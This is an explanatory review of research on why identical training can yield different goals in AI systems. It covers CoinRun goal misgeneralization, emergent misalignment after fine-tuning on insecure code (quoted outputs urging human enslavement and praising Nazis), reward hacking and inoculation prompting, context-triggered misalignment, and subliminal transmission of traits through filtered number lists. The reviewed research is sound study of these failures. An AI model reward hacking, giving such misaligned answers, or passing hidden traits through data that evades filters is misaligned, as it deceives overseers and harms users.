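| Byrnes | Innate circuits make his feelings matter to her, and learned predictors connect them with him | If it learns mainly from reward, it will be indifferent to people; if it imitates human text, it may act kindly |
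| Millidge | She learned what friendship is from other people, and acts on the idea | It can learn the idea from text, but will act on it only if its training connects the idea to behaviour |

Suppose the network is an AI assistant that books appointments, and it reads a message saying that the user's friend is seriously ill. Turner and Pope's account implies that it will respond with concern if the situation resembles ones where showing concern was rewarded. Byrnes's account implies that an assistant trained purely to fill the calendar will treat the illness only as information about who is available. Millidge's account implies that a network trained on human writing will at least be able to predict what a friend would do.

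One reader of Turner and Pope said that their account of childhood sounds like reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's ratings of its answers. The reader considered this a weakness because such training can reward deception. For example, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. A defender of the theory replied that if children acquire their values in a similar way, then this kind of training is the only process known to have produced human values, and anyone who says it cannot work for AI must explain why it works for children.

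In Byrnes's account, the explanation is that the rewards are different. A rater's approval depends on how an answer looks to the rater. If Byrnes's sketch is correct, Nina's innate rewards also depend on what she believes Sam is feeling, so she could be unhappy about Sam's illness even if nobody found out how she had reacted. This explanation depends on the sketch being correct, and Byrnes is least sure about its last step.

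The defender also argued that a reward strengthens whatever thoughts produced the behaviour, and that these need not have been about deceiving anyone. That seems right, but the thoughts need not have been about helping anyone either. Nina could make Sam smile by giving him so many sweets that he is sick afterwards. If she cares about Sam, she will stop once she understands this, but if she has come to want only the smile, she will carry on. Until he is first sick, both motives would lead her to give him sweets and would earn her the same reward.

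## Identical training scores, different goals

Nina's rewards alone could not show why she gave Sam sweets. Researchers can study this kind of ambiguity more cleanly in networks, by keeping the reward, learning algorithm, training data and hardware the same and comparing how the trained systems behave in new situations. Differences between brains and machines cannot affect such a comparison. If two networks can behave differently despite sharing an objective and a learning algorithm, then sharing them will not guarantee that a brain and a network behave alike either.

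### Running past the coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent controlled by a network starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

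Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. A system misgeneralizes its goal when, in a new environment, it keeps its skills but earns little reward because it uses them to pursue something else. An agent that fell into the first pit would also earn little reward, but it would have lost its skills and so could do less damage.

The agents were not quite indifferent to the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a character would hit an invisible coin by accident, and their agents hit the coin somewhat more often than that. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar gap, with a standard agent getting the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. This difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

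"Run to the end" is also only one description of what the agents had learned, since they might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same reward. This matters for the comparison with dopamine because temporal-difference learning describes how a critic learns, and someone who predicted the critic's values correctly could still have been wrong about where the agent would go.

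In another test, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials where the red line blocked the way. The reward didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference for colour came from the network, its training method or the images.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents from different random starting points and found the same behaviour each time. An older experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google, shows that separate training runs can also produce models that behave differently.

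McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times, training it further to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each run started from the same pretrained copy of BERT. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of one small component that gives the final answer.

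All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentences of the kind used in training. Of the 9,815 examples, every model got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test on which a common shortcut fails. In ordinary examples, if every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the first usually implies the second. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would score 50% on this test. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like this one, with the subject and object swapped, and from 5% to 55% on the wider category of sentences where the shortcut fails in this way.

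Some variation between runs is just luck with the test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning BERT 1,000 times on another task. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 if the supply of test questions were unlimited. Luck of that size cannot explain a range from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) also found a difference inside McCoy's models. Those that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of weight settings with low training error. In Cao and Yamins's picture, training had climbed two different peaks of about the same height.

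BERT was classifying sentences, so saying that any of these models had a goal would be a stretch. But the experiment tests more strictly than CoinRun whether a learning process determines its result. The models shared a problem, a learning algorithm, a dataset and nearly all their starting weights, and their training scores barely predicted how they would handle sentences with the subject and object swapped.

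### Two rewards that recommend the same actions

A small example shows why training can fail to determine an agent's goal. An agent starts on square 3 of a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right. It can step left or right, and the game ends when it earns a point. The coin rule awards the point for reaching the coin, while the end rule awards it for reaching square 5. Each step of delay reduces the point's value by a tenth, so a point earned on the second move is worth 0.9.

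In training, the coin is always on square 5. If the agent steps right first, it can earn the point on its second move. If it steps left first, it can't earn the point until its fourth move, when the point is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. After training, someone moves the coin to square 2.

| Reward rule | Where the coin is | Value of stepping left | Value of stepping right | Best first move |
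|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Square 5 | 0.73 | 0.90 | Right |
| End | Square 5 | 0.73 | 0.90 | Right |
| Coin | Square 2 | 1.00 | 0.81 | Left |
| End | Square 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 | Right |

While the coin stays on square 5, both rules give the same reward for every possible series of moves. A temporal-difference learner would therefore make the same errors and corrections under either rule and end up with the same weights. The designer may have intended the coin rule, but nothing in training reflects that.

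When the coin moves, the agent's behavior depends on the inductive bias of its network and training method, meaning the kinds of patterns they tend to pick up. Langosco and colleagues expect a substitute goal to win when it is simpler than the intended one or when pursuing it leads to reward more often along the way. They illustrate the second case with mazes in which keys open chests and only the chests earn points. Their agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

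### Separating preferences from planning

Moving the coin reveals which rule the agent in the corridor follows. Similarly, watching a system in enough situations can reveal what it wants if the system is known to choose well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this does not work for a system that may plan badly, as people often do.

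They divide a decision-maker into a reward function R, which represents its preferences, and a planner p, which turns preferences into behaviour. Behaviour is a policy π, which gives an action for every situation. A pair fits the behaviour if

p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π proves this.

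Suppose an agent in the corridor steps right wherever the coin is. All of these descriptions fit everything it does:

- It wants to reach the end, and plans well.
- It wants the coin, but plans as if the coin were always at the end.
- It has no preferences, and its planner steps right whatever the reward function.
- It likes each step to the right for its own sake, and always takes the action it likes most at that moment.
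- It dislikes each step to the right, and always takes the action it likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the last three pairs, absurd as they seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to generate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three absurd pairs need only a few lines beyond the behaviour, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. A sensible account of a real person is longer, because it has to describe that person's biases. Another account of about the same length fits the behaviour too, giving the person exactly the opposite preferences and a planner that acts against them.

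The results about simplicity depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that expresses the sensible account in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call these results semi-formal. The theorem about planners doesn't depend on the choice of language.

People can work out what others want, but Armstrong and Mindermann say that they do so with assumptions that observation alone can't supply, such as what counts as a mistake. Observers often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. This is a problem for the computational-level reply. A researcher who watches a network and infers its motives as she would a person's is assuming that the network's planning resembles a person's, which is the sort of resemblance the reply was supposed to establish.

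The theorem concerns only behaviour. Researchers who can look inside a network have further evidence, as Langosco and colleagues did when they read the critic's values. But those values indicated that the wall was the goal, and the agent ran through it, so researchers would still have to decide which part of the system counts as its preferences.

### Insecure code and what spread from it

In February 2025, researchers reported a case of unexpected generalization in much larger models, which they later described in Nature (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

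It also changed in ways that had nothing to do with programming. When asked for its thoughts about AI, it wrote that humans should be enslaved. It praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

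They compared the model with three others:

- A model trained on secure answers to similar requests.
- A model trained to stop refusing harmful requests. It then complied with them but did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code model usually went on refusing.
- A model trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security.

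None of the three showed similar misalignment. The last comparison matters most here because both models learned to produce the same code, by the same method, from the same starting point. Loosely described, they solved the same problem, yet only one praised Nazis. Betley and colleagues infer that the intention the answers seem to express is what matters. Supplying flawed code looks helpful when the user has asked for the flaw, but malicious when the flaw is hidden from an unsuspecting user.

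The 20% figure depends on the choice of questions. The rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out. A separate copy of GPT-4o graded the answers for harmfulness. Betley and colleagues say that such tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

"Emergent Misalignment" distinguishes its result from goal misgeneralization. A CoinRun agent pursues one thing and gets around obstacles to reach it, whereas the model trained on insecure code gives bad answers on many subjects without a coherent goal. In the terms used here, the paper shows a change in how the model generalizes but does not establish a new motive.

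### Why a narrow lesson spreads

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes two explanations for why fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its unrelated behaviour. On the inference account, the model has learned to represent what kind of author produces a given text, and fine-tuning shifts its estimate of the author. On the by-product account, fine-tuning changes whatever parts of the network help with the narrow task, and some of those parts also affect unrelated behaviour.

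Some invented numbers show how the inference account would work. Suppose the model starts with a 1% estimate that its answers come from a malicious author. A malicious author would give flawed code without comment 80% of the time, and a decent author would do so by accident 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one such example raises the estimate to 7%, two raise it to 39% and three to 84%. If the user has asked for flawed code, both kinds of author would supply it equally often, so the examples are not evidence of malice and the estimate stays at 1%. Training could have a similar effect even if the network calculates nothing like this.

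The comparison with requested code fits the inference account but doesn't rule out the other account. A chatbot that already supplies flawed code on request needs little retraining to do so, and small changes to the network may have small side effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests both accounts on one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and reports that a set of internal directions present before fine-tuning carries the broad misalignment.

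Other experiments in 2026 confirmed the effect and extended it to more data and models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, which the researchers had found in the original model, lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. The direction therefore still had a similar effect after fine-tuning, although much of the misalignment remained. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a network learns broad misalignment more easily than the narrow solution. If so, the insecure-code model resembles the CoinRun agent in one respect, since Langosco and colleagues also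 expected the agent to learn the easier pattern.

The cause remains in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that the results supporting each explanation can't be compared, because they come from different models, data and training methods. It also objects to using one misalignment rate to describe a model's behavior. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things. Two models could have the same rate and behave quite differently, much as the BERT models did despite having nearly the same training score.

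### Describing the conduct as permitted

Reward hacking means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task as intended. It can lead to broad misalignment. In late 2025, several groups found that they could change how reward hacking generalized by changing the text given to the model during training.

The technique is called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first illustrate it with a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to arithmetic problems written in Spanish and in all capitals. Normally the model would pick up both habits. But when every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English without the instruction, though still often in capitals. Because the instruction already prompted the model to use Spanish, training did less to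 make Spanish a general habit.

To reduce emergent misalignment, researchers placed the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and removed it for testing. This greatly reduced misaligned answers in models trained on insecure code or reward hacking, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Telling the model only that it wrote code for users did not help, and neither did an irrelevant string of characters, so the effect depended on the instruction's meaning.

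One of their datasets complicates the idea that apparent malice causes the problem. It contained only unusual tastes, such as recorder solos played out of tune, yet training on it still produced some misaligned answers, while training on popular tastes did not. The instruction about being evil helped with this dataset too. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats the odd tastes as a sign of bad intentions, but any sufficiently strange data might push a model away from its usual manner.

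Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, explicitly asked models for the unwanted behaviour during training. In four settings, including reward hacking, the models learned less of that behaviour and still gained most of the intended abilities. Instructions that brought out more of the behaviour before training also worked better as inoculation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports the same pattern in two small Qwen models, which hacked nearly 100% of the time with the instruction present in training and almost never once it was removed.

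Those experiments used small models or artificial data. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried the technique when training its own commercial models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers, MacDiarmid and colleagues, told the model that reward hacking was allowed and found much less broad misalignment as a result. The reward was the same whether or not the model had permission, so anyone inferring the trained model's motivation from its reward function would have had to give the same answer in both cases.

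People show a similar pattern. Someone who bluffs at poker every week does not usually become a liar, because the rules of poker permit bluffing. This resemblance may be a sign that people and language models generalize alike, as a defender of the reply could argue, but the models' training data would also explain it, without a shared learning algorithm. The models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which permission changes what an act implies about the person who does it. That explanation would give no reason to expect the same of a system that had never been trained on human text.

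The parallel also fails because a poker player does not start lying when a friend asks her to be honest. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models that had trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. When they told these models to be truth-seeking, or to be direct and honest, the models gave misaligned answers again. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not.

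Dubiński and colleagues also found differences between models trained from the same starting model with the same data and algorithm, as McCoy's were. They trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching facts about Hitler's life, along with an instruction meant to keep the model from taking on his identity in general. The instruction worked in nine copies. They then asked those nine for their names, using the format of the 90 answers and adding the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" Some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

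### Would richer training data fix the goal?

A defender of the reply can say that all these systems were trained poorly. The coin was always in the same place, the shortcut nearly always worked, and nobody would train a real product only on insecure code. Children meet their friends in many different situations, and a system with equally varied experience might have to learn the intended goal.

Experiments in CoinRun give this some support. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go to the coin, and randomizing its position in more levels increased this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

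The training levels have to vary in the right way, though. The original agents had trained on 100,000 different levels and learned to handle all sorts of obstacles, but they learned nothing about whether the coin mattered. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

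Even with the right kind of variety in training, other rules may still earn a perfect score. Suppose the designers of the corridor move the coin to square 2 in 2 of every 100 levels, and those two levels happen to have blue walls. An agent that always runs to the right then scores 98 points, and one that goes for the coin scores 100, so their scores distinguish them. But an agent that goes for the coin when the walls are blue, and otherwise runs to the right, also scores 100.

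Dubiński and colleagues found language models that behave like this last agent. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip.

They also tested whether ordinary, helpful conversations would undo the effect of insecure code. The table's last column gives the rate when the question included wording like that in the training data, such as a request to write the answer as Python code or a note that the answer was for a class.

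| Model and training | Misaligned answers to plain questions | With wording like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users asked for | Near 0% | 7.1% |
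| GPT-4o, insecure code that users asked for | Not misaligned in the original tests | 0.3% |

The last two rows qualify the original comparison with requested code. Asking for the code prevents misalignment in plain conversation, but in GPT-4.1 some misalignment returns when the question resembles the training requests. A GPT-4.1 model trained on secure code showed near-zero misalignment with either wording, so the wording alone did not cause it.

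Mixing in good data can therefore make a model look well behaved when it still misbehaves in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment with only 5% insecure code when they asked for answers in the form of code. Earlier work cited by Betley and colleagues had found broad misalignment only when at least 75% of the code was insecure. Extra training on good conversations worked better than mixing in good data, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.41%, which is low but still about ten times the rate for plain questions.

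*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports an objection from Minder and colleagues that training on narrow data is a poor stand-in for how companies train their models. They recommend mixing in ordinary data. The recipe and conversation experiments do this, but they are still small and artificial. In Anthropic's more realistic training, MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misalignment that appeared only in some contexts after further training on human feedback, which makes the effect harder to dismiss as an artefact of small experiments.

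Richer data only has to exclude the rules that a particular network is likely to learn, not every possible rule. In CoinRun, the researchers knew which coincidence to break up because they had created it. Nobody has a list of the coincidences in a language model's training data, and knowing what people would learn from that data helps little unless the same patterns are easy for the network to learn. A person told to fetch yellow lines, then shown a yellow gem and a red line, might at least ask which one was wanted.

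Researchers have also tried to make up for missing examples in *CoinRun* by letting an agent keep learning in levels where the coin had moved, without telling it what earned points there. This agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level. But it had to practise in the changed levels first, so the designers had to know in advance what kind of change to prepare it for.

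## Preferences passed on through number sequences

A reader could have seen that something was wrong with the insecure code described above. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can also pick up a preference from data that shows no visible sign of it. They told one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to favour owls too.

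This matters for the computational-level reply because the result depends on details that descriptions of a learning algorithm usually leave out, such as a network's exact starting weights.

### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues start with two copies of one model. They instruct the first copy, the teacher, to love owls, then repeatedly ask it to continue a series of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical request, which lists five numbers and asks for up to ten more, with at most three digits each and no other text. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. Cloud and colleagues then fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the remaining requests and replies, without showing it the instruction about owls.

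Afterwards, the researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings. They compare its answers with those of the original model and of a model fine-tuned on numbers that the original wrote without any instruction. The second comparison rules out that training on numbers makes any model fonder of owls. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students mentioned owls over 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12%.

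Other animals and trees gave similar results. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that Cloud's group found the effect for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even when the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the misaligned teacher's output. In another version, a teacher trained on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct answers with reasoning that looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. A news report by Hughes, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, takes its title from a misaligned answer.

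Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the traits by reading many examples and by having language models classify the data, but neither method reliably found any. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. This is better evidence that the lists contain no message about owls, because other capable models should have been able to read a coded message. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

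The study appeared in Nature in April 2026. According to Nature Asia, the researchers see the simplicity of traits such as a favourite animal as a limitation and consider the mechanism unclear.

### One small step toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the result. If a student and a teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of training on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

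A network with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose its score for writing a certain number is a + b, its score for naming an owl is 3a − b, and both weights start at 0. One training step that raises the owl score changes the teacher's weights to 0.3 and −0.1. As a side effect, its number score rises from 0 to 0.2. The student then trains only to match the teacher's number score. Both weights affect that score equally, so a training step raises each to 0.1.

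| Network | a | b | Number score | Owl score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher after a step of owl training | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Student after a step of number training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The student now has a fifth of the teacher's owl score without having trained on owls. In a real network, the effect of changing a weight depends on all the other weights, so a student that started with different weights might have an owl score of b − 3a instead. Training on the same numbers would then lower its owl score to −0.2.

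In general, let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after a small change. Let J be a table of how much each output on the training examples changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about ηJᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To find out whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two together:

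Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student either moves toward the teacher or, if the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs, stays where it is. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses similar algebra to show that if the teacher's change was a step toward doing some task better, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot make the student worse at that task. If the student starts from other weights, its own table of effects replaces Jᵀ, so the product is no longer a square and can be negative.

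The theorem covers a single small training step, while real training takes thousands. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, so it does not directly apply to the main owl experiment, where the teacher was only given an instruction and had the same weights as the student.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment 100 times to study the effect over many training steps. Each network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that stand for nothing.

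1. The teacher and the student start with the same random weights.
2. The teacher trains on 50,000 images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. Its extra outputs change too, because all the outputs depend on the same inner layers.
3. The student trains on images of random noise, and only to match the teacher's three extra outputs.
4. The researchers test the student on real digits.

The students recognised 55% of the digits on average, and between 26% and 76% in individual runs. Guessing would get about 10%. The students' training data contained no digits, and their digit outputs were never trained.

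At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would best match the teacher's extra outputs with the direction that would best improve digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction), but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the shared part from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs just as well. So in this network, nearly all of what the student learned about digits came from a very weak push toward the teacher's ability, repeated over many steps.

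The teacher's weights must also stay fairly close to their starting values. In a similar experiment, Zhang and Chen (*Quantum Subliminal Learning*, 2026) found that students improved as the teacher's weights moved further from those values, then got worse once the weights had moved too far.

### Steering vectors

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation that applies to language models, including cases where the teacher was only given an instruction. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to this activity to change what the model does, such as making it cheerful or making it talk about cats. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs.

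On this account, instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its activity much as adding a steering vector would. The shift makes the teacher talk about cats and, through accidental connections in that particular network, slightly changes which numbers it writes. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the changes in the numbers. Training the student to reproduce those numbers gives it a similar shift, which makes it talk about cats too.

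Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that the instruction caused in the teacher and the average shift that training caused in the student. The two became increasingly similar during training. They then intervened on both models:

- They removed the shift from a teacher that still had its instruction. Its numbers then had almost no effect on students.
- They added the shift to a model without the instruction. Its numbers made students favour the animal.
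- They added the student's shift to the original model, which then favoured the animal more often.
- They undid the shift in a trained student, and more than half of the behaviour disappeared.

These interventions are much better evidence than a similarity between two measurements, though the last one shows that the vector explains only part of the effect. The account also predicts which preferences will spread. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired a preference only if adding the vector could produce it in the original model. Neither training nor adding the vector produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Students trained to imitate a teacher with a random vector also learned that vector, but acquired no recognisable trait, because the vector had no particular meaning in the model.

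Preferences fail to transfer between different models because the models represent concepts differently. Vectors from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the corresponding instruction.

### Optimizers and adapters

An optimizer is the rule that turns training errors into changes in the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies each weight's gradient, the slope of the error with respect to that weight, by the same learning rate. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam also divide each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

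Suppose one weight has gradients of around 100, sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and another has a steady gradient of 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.001, SGD changes the first weight by about 0.1 at each step and the second by only 0.00001. A learning rate high enough to change the second weight much faster would make the first unstable. Adam changes both by similar amounts, so a small but steady signal can build up.

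Blank and colleagues think the push toward the teacher's vector is a signal of this kind. In their language models, students trained with SGD predicted the numbers about as well as students trained with Adam, but did not acquire the preference. They concluded that adaptive optimizers are necessary for subliminal learning in language models. That conclusion seems too strong, because others have got the effect with SGD. Nief and colleagues did so with a suitable learning rate, and Feng and colleagues by using more data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also did so in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, but needed a much higher learning rate than with Adam. Blank and colleagues tried one published recipe for SGD and could not reproduce its result, so the effect is at least harder to get with SGD.

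A similar dispute concerns low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The add-on's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each block of weights. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, and concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues say this pattern came from not tuning the learning rate separately for each rank. With tuning, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on the same 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Producing the effect by training all the weights took far more data.

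### Changing only the seed

Two base models from different companies differ in many ways, so the failed transfer between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 does not show which difference matters. Tang and colleagues separated some of these differences using Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers had trained the same design several times with different random seeds. A random seed is a number from which software generates random choices, including a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Some of the published models were supposed to have different initial weights but did not, so Tang's group trained new ones.

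The researchers fine-tuned teacher models to prefer an animal and trained student models on numbers the teachers generated, using many different settings. They counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers did.

| What the teacher's and student's base models shared | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
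|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| First weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not first weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Every row is well above chance, so a shared start is not necessary, but it makes a large difference. The theorem does not cover the lower three rows, because it requires the teacher and student to have the same weights when their fine-tuning begins. Two models that see their pretraining data in a different order have different weights by then, even if they began pretraining with the same ones.

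Preferences also passed between Pythia models of different sizes, and between Pythia and OLMo. The strongest effects across Pythia models often came after such long training that the students got worse at ordinary language. In another set of experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities included ones for animal names, and when Tang and colleagues left these out of the training signal, almost nothing passed from the smallest Pythia model to a larger one.

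Part of the signal may be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw that preserved only how often each number came first in a list. Between copies of the same model, this kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers across lists sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, where the order seems to matter more. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher acts essentially as a random network when it turns a preference into numbers, so only a student with the same accidental structure can trace the numbers back to the preference. This explanation fits the failures between large models better than it fits the Pythia results.

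The result also depends on other random choices. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers affected it much more than the seed used to train the student.

### Which level do the starting weights belong to?

Two students of the same design, trained on the same numbers with the same optimizer, are solving the same problem. But a student that starts as a copy of the teacher's base model is much more likely to acquire the teacher's preference than one that starts from a model trained from different random weights.

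Ku and colleagues place weights at the implementational level. If they are right, the hardware-independence premise is false in this case, but starting weights are not much like physical hardware such as gears or chips.

Starting weights are more like a total that a cashier has forgotten to clear. If the register still holds 40 from the last customer, adding 3 and 4 gives 47. The gears and the steps of addition both work correctly, and the 40 is information that the steps work on. Starting weights are likewise information that a learning process works on. After training, the weights also determine which representations and steps the network uses. In both roles, the weights seem to fit better at the algorithmic level. A seed belongs at the same level as whatever it generates, so a seed for starting weights belongs there too.

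Treating a network's exact starting weights as part of its learning algorithm saves the hardware-independence premise, but it makes the algorithm very specific, since even the smallest Pythia model in these experiments has about 160 million weights. Two training runs with different seeds would then have different algorithms, and a brain would certainly not share one with a network, so the same-algorithm premise would be false.

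A defender could describe the algorithm more loosely, as starting with random weights and repeatedly reducing prediction error. Two networks with different seeds share that algorithm, and perhaps a brain does too. But this description leaves out whatever made one student favour owls and the other not, so it does not determine what the system prefers. The reply works only if one description of the algorithm makes both premises true, and neither the stricter description nor this one does.

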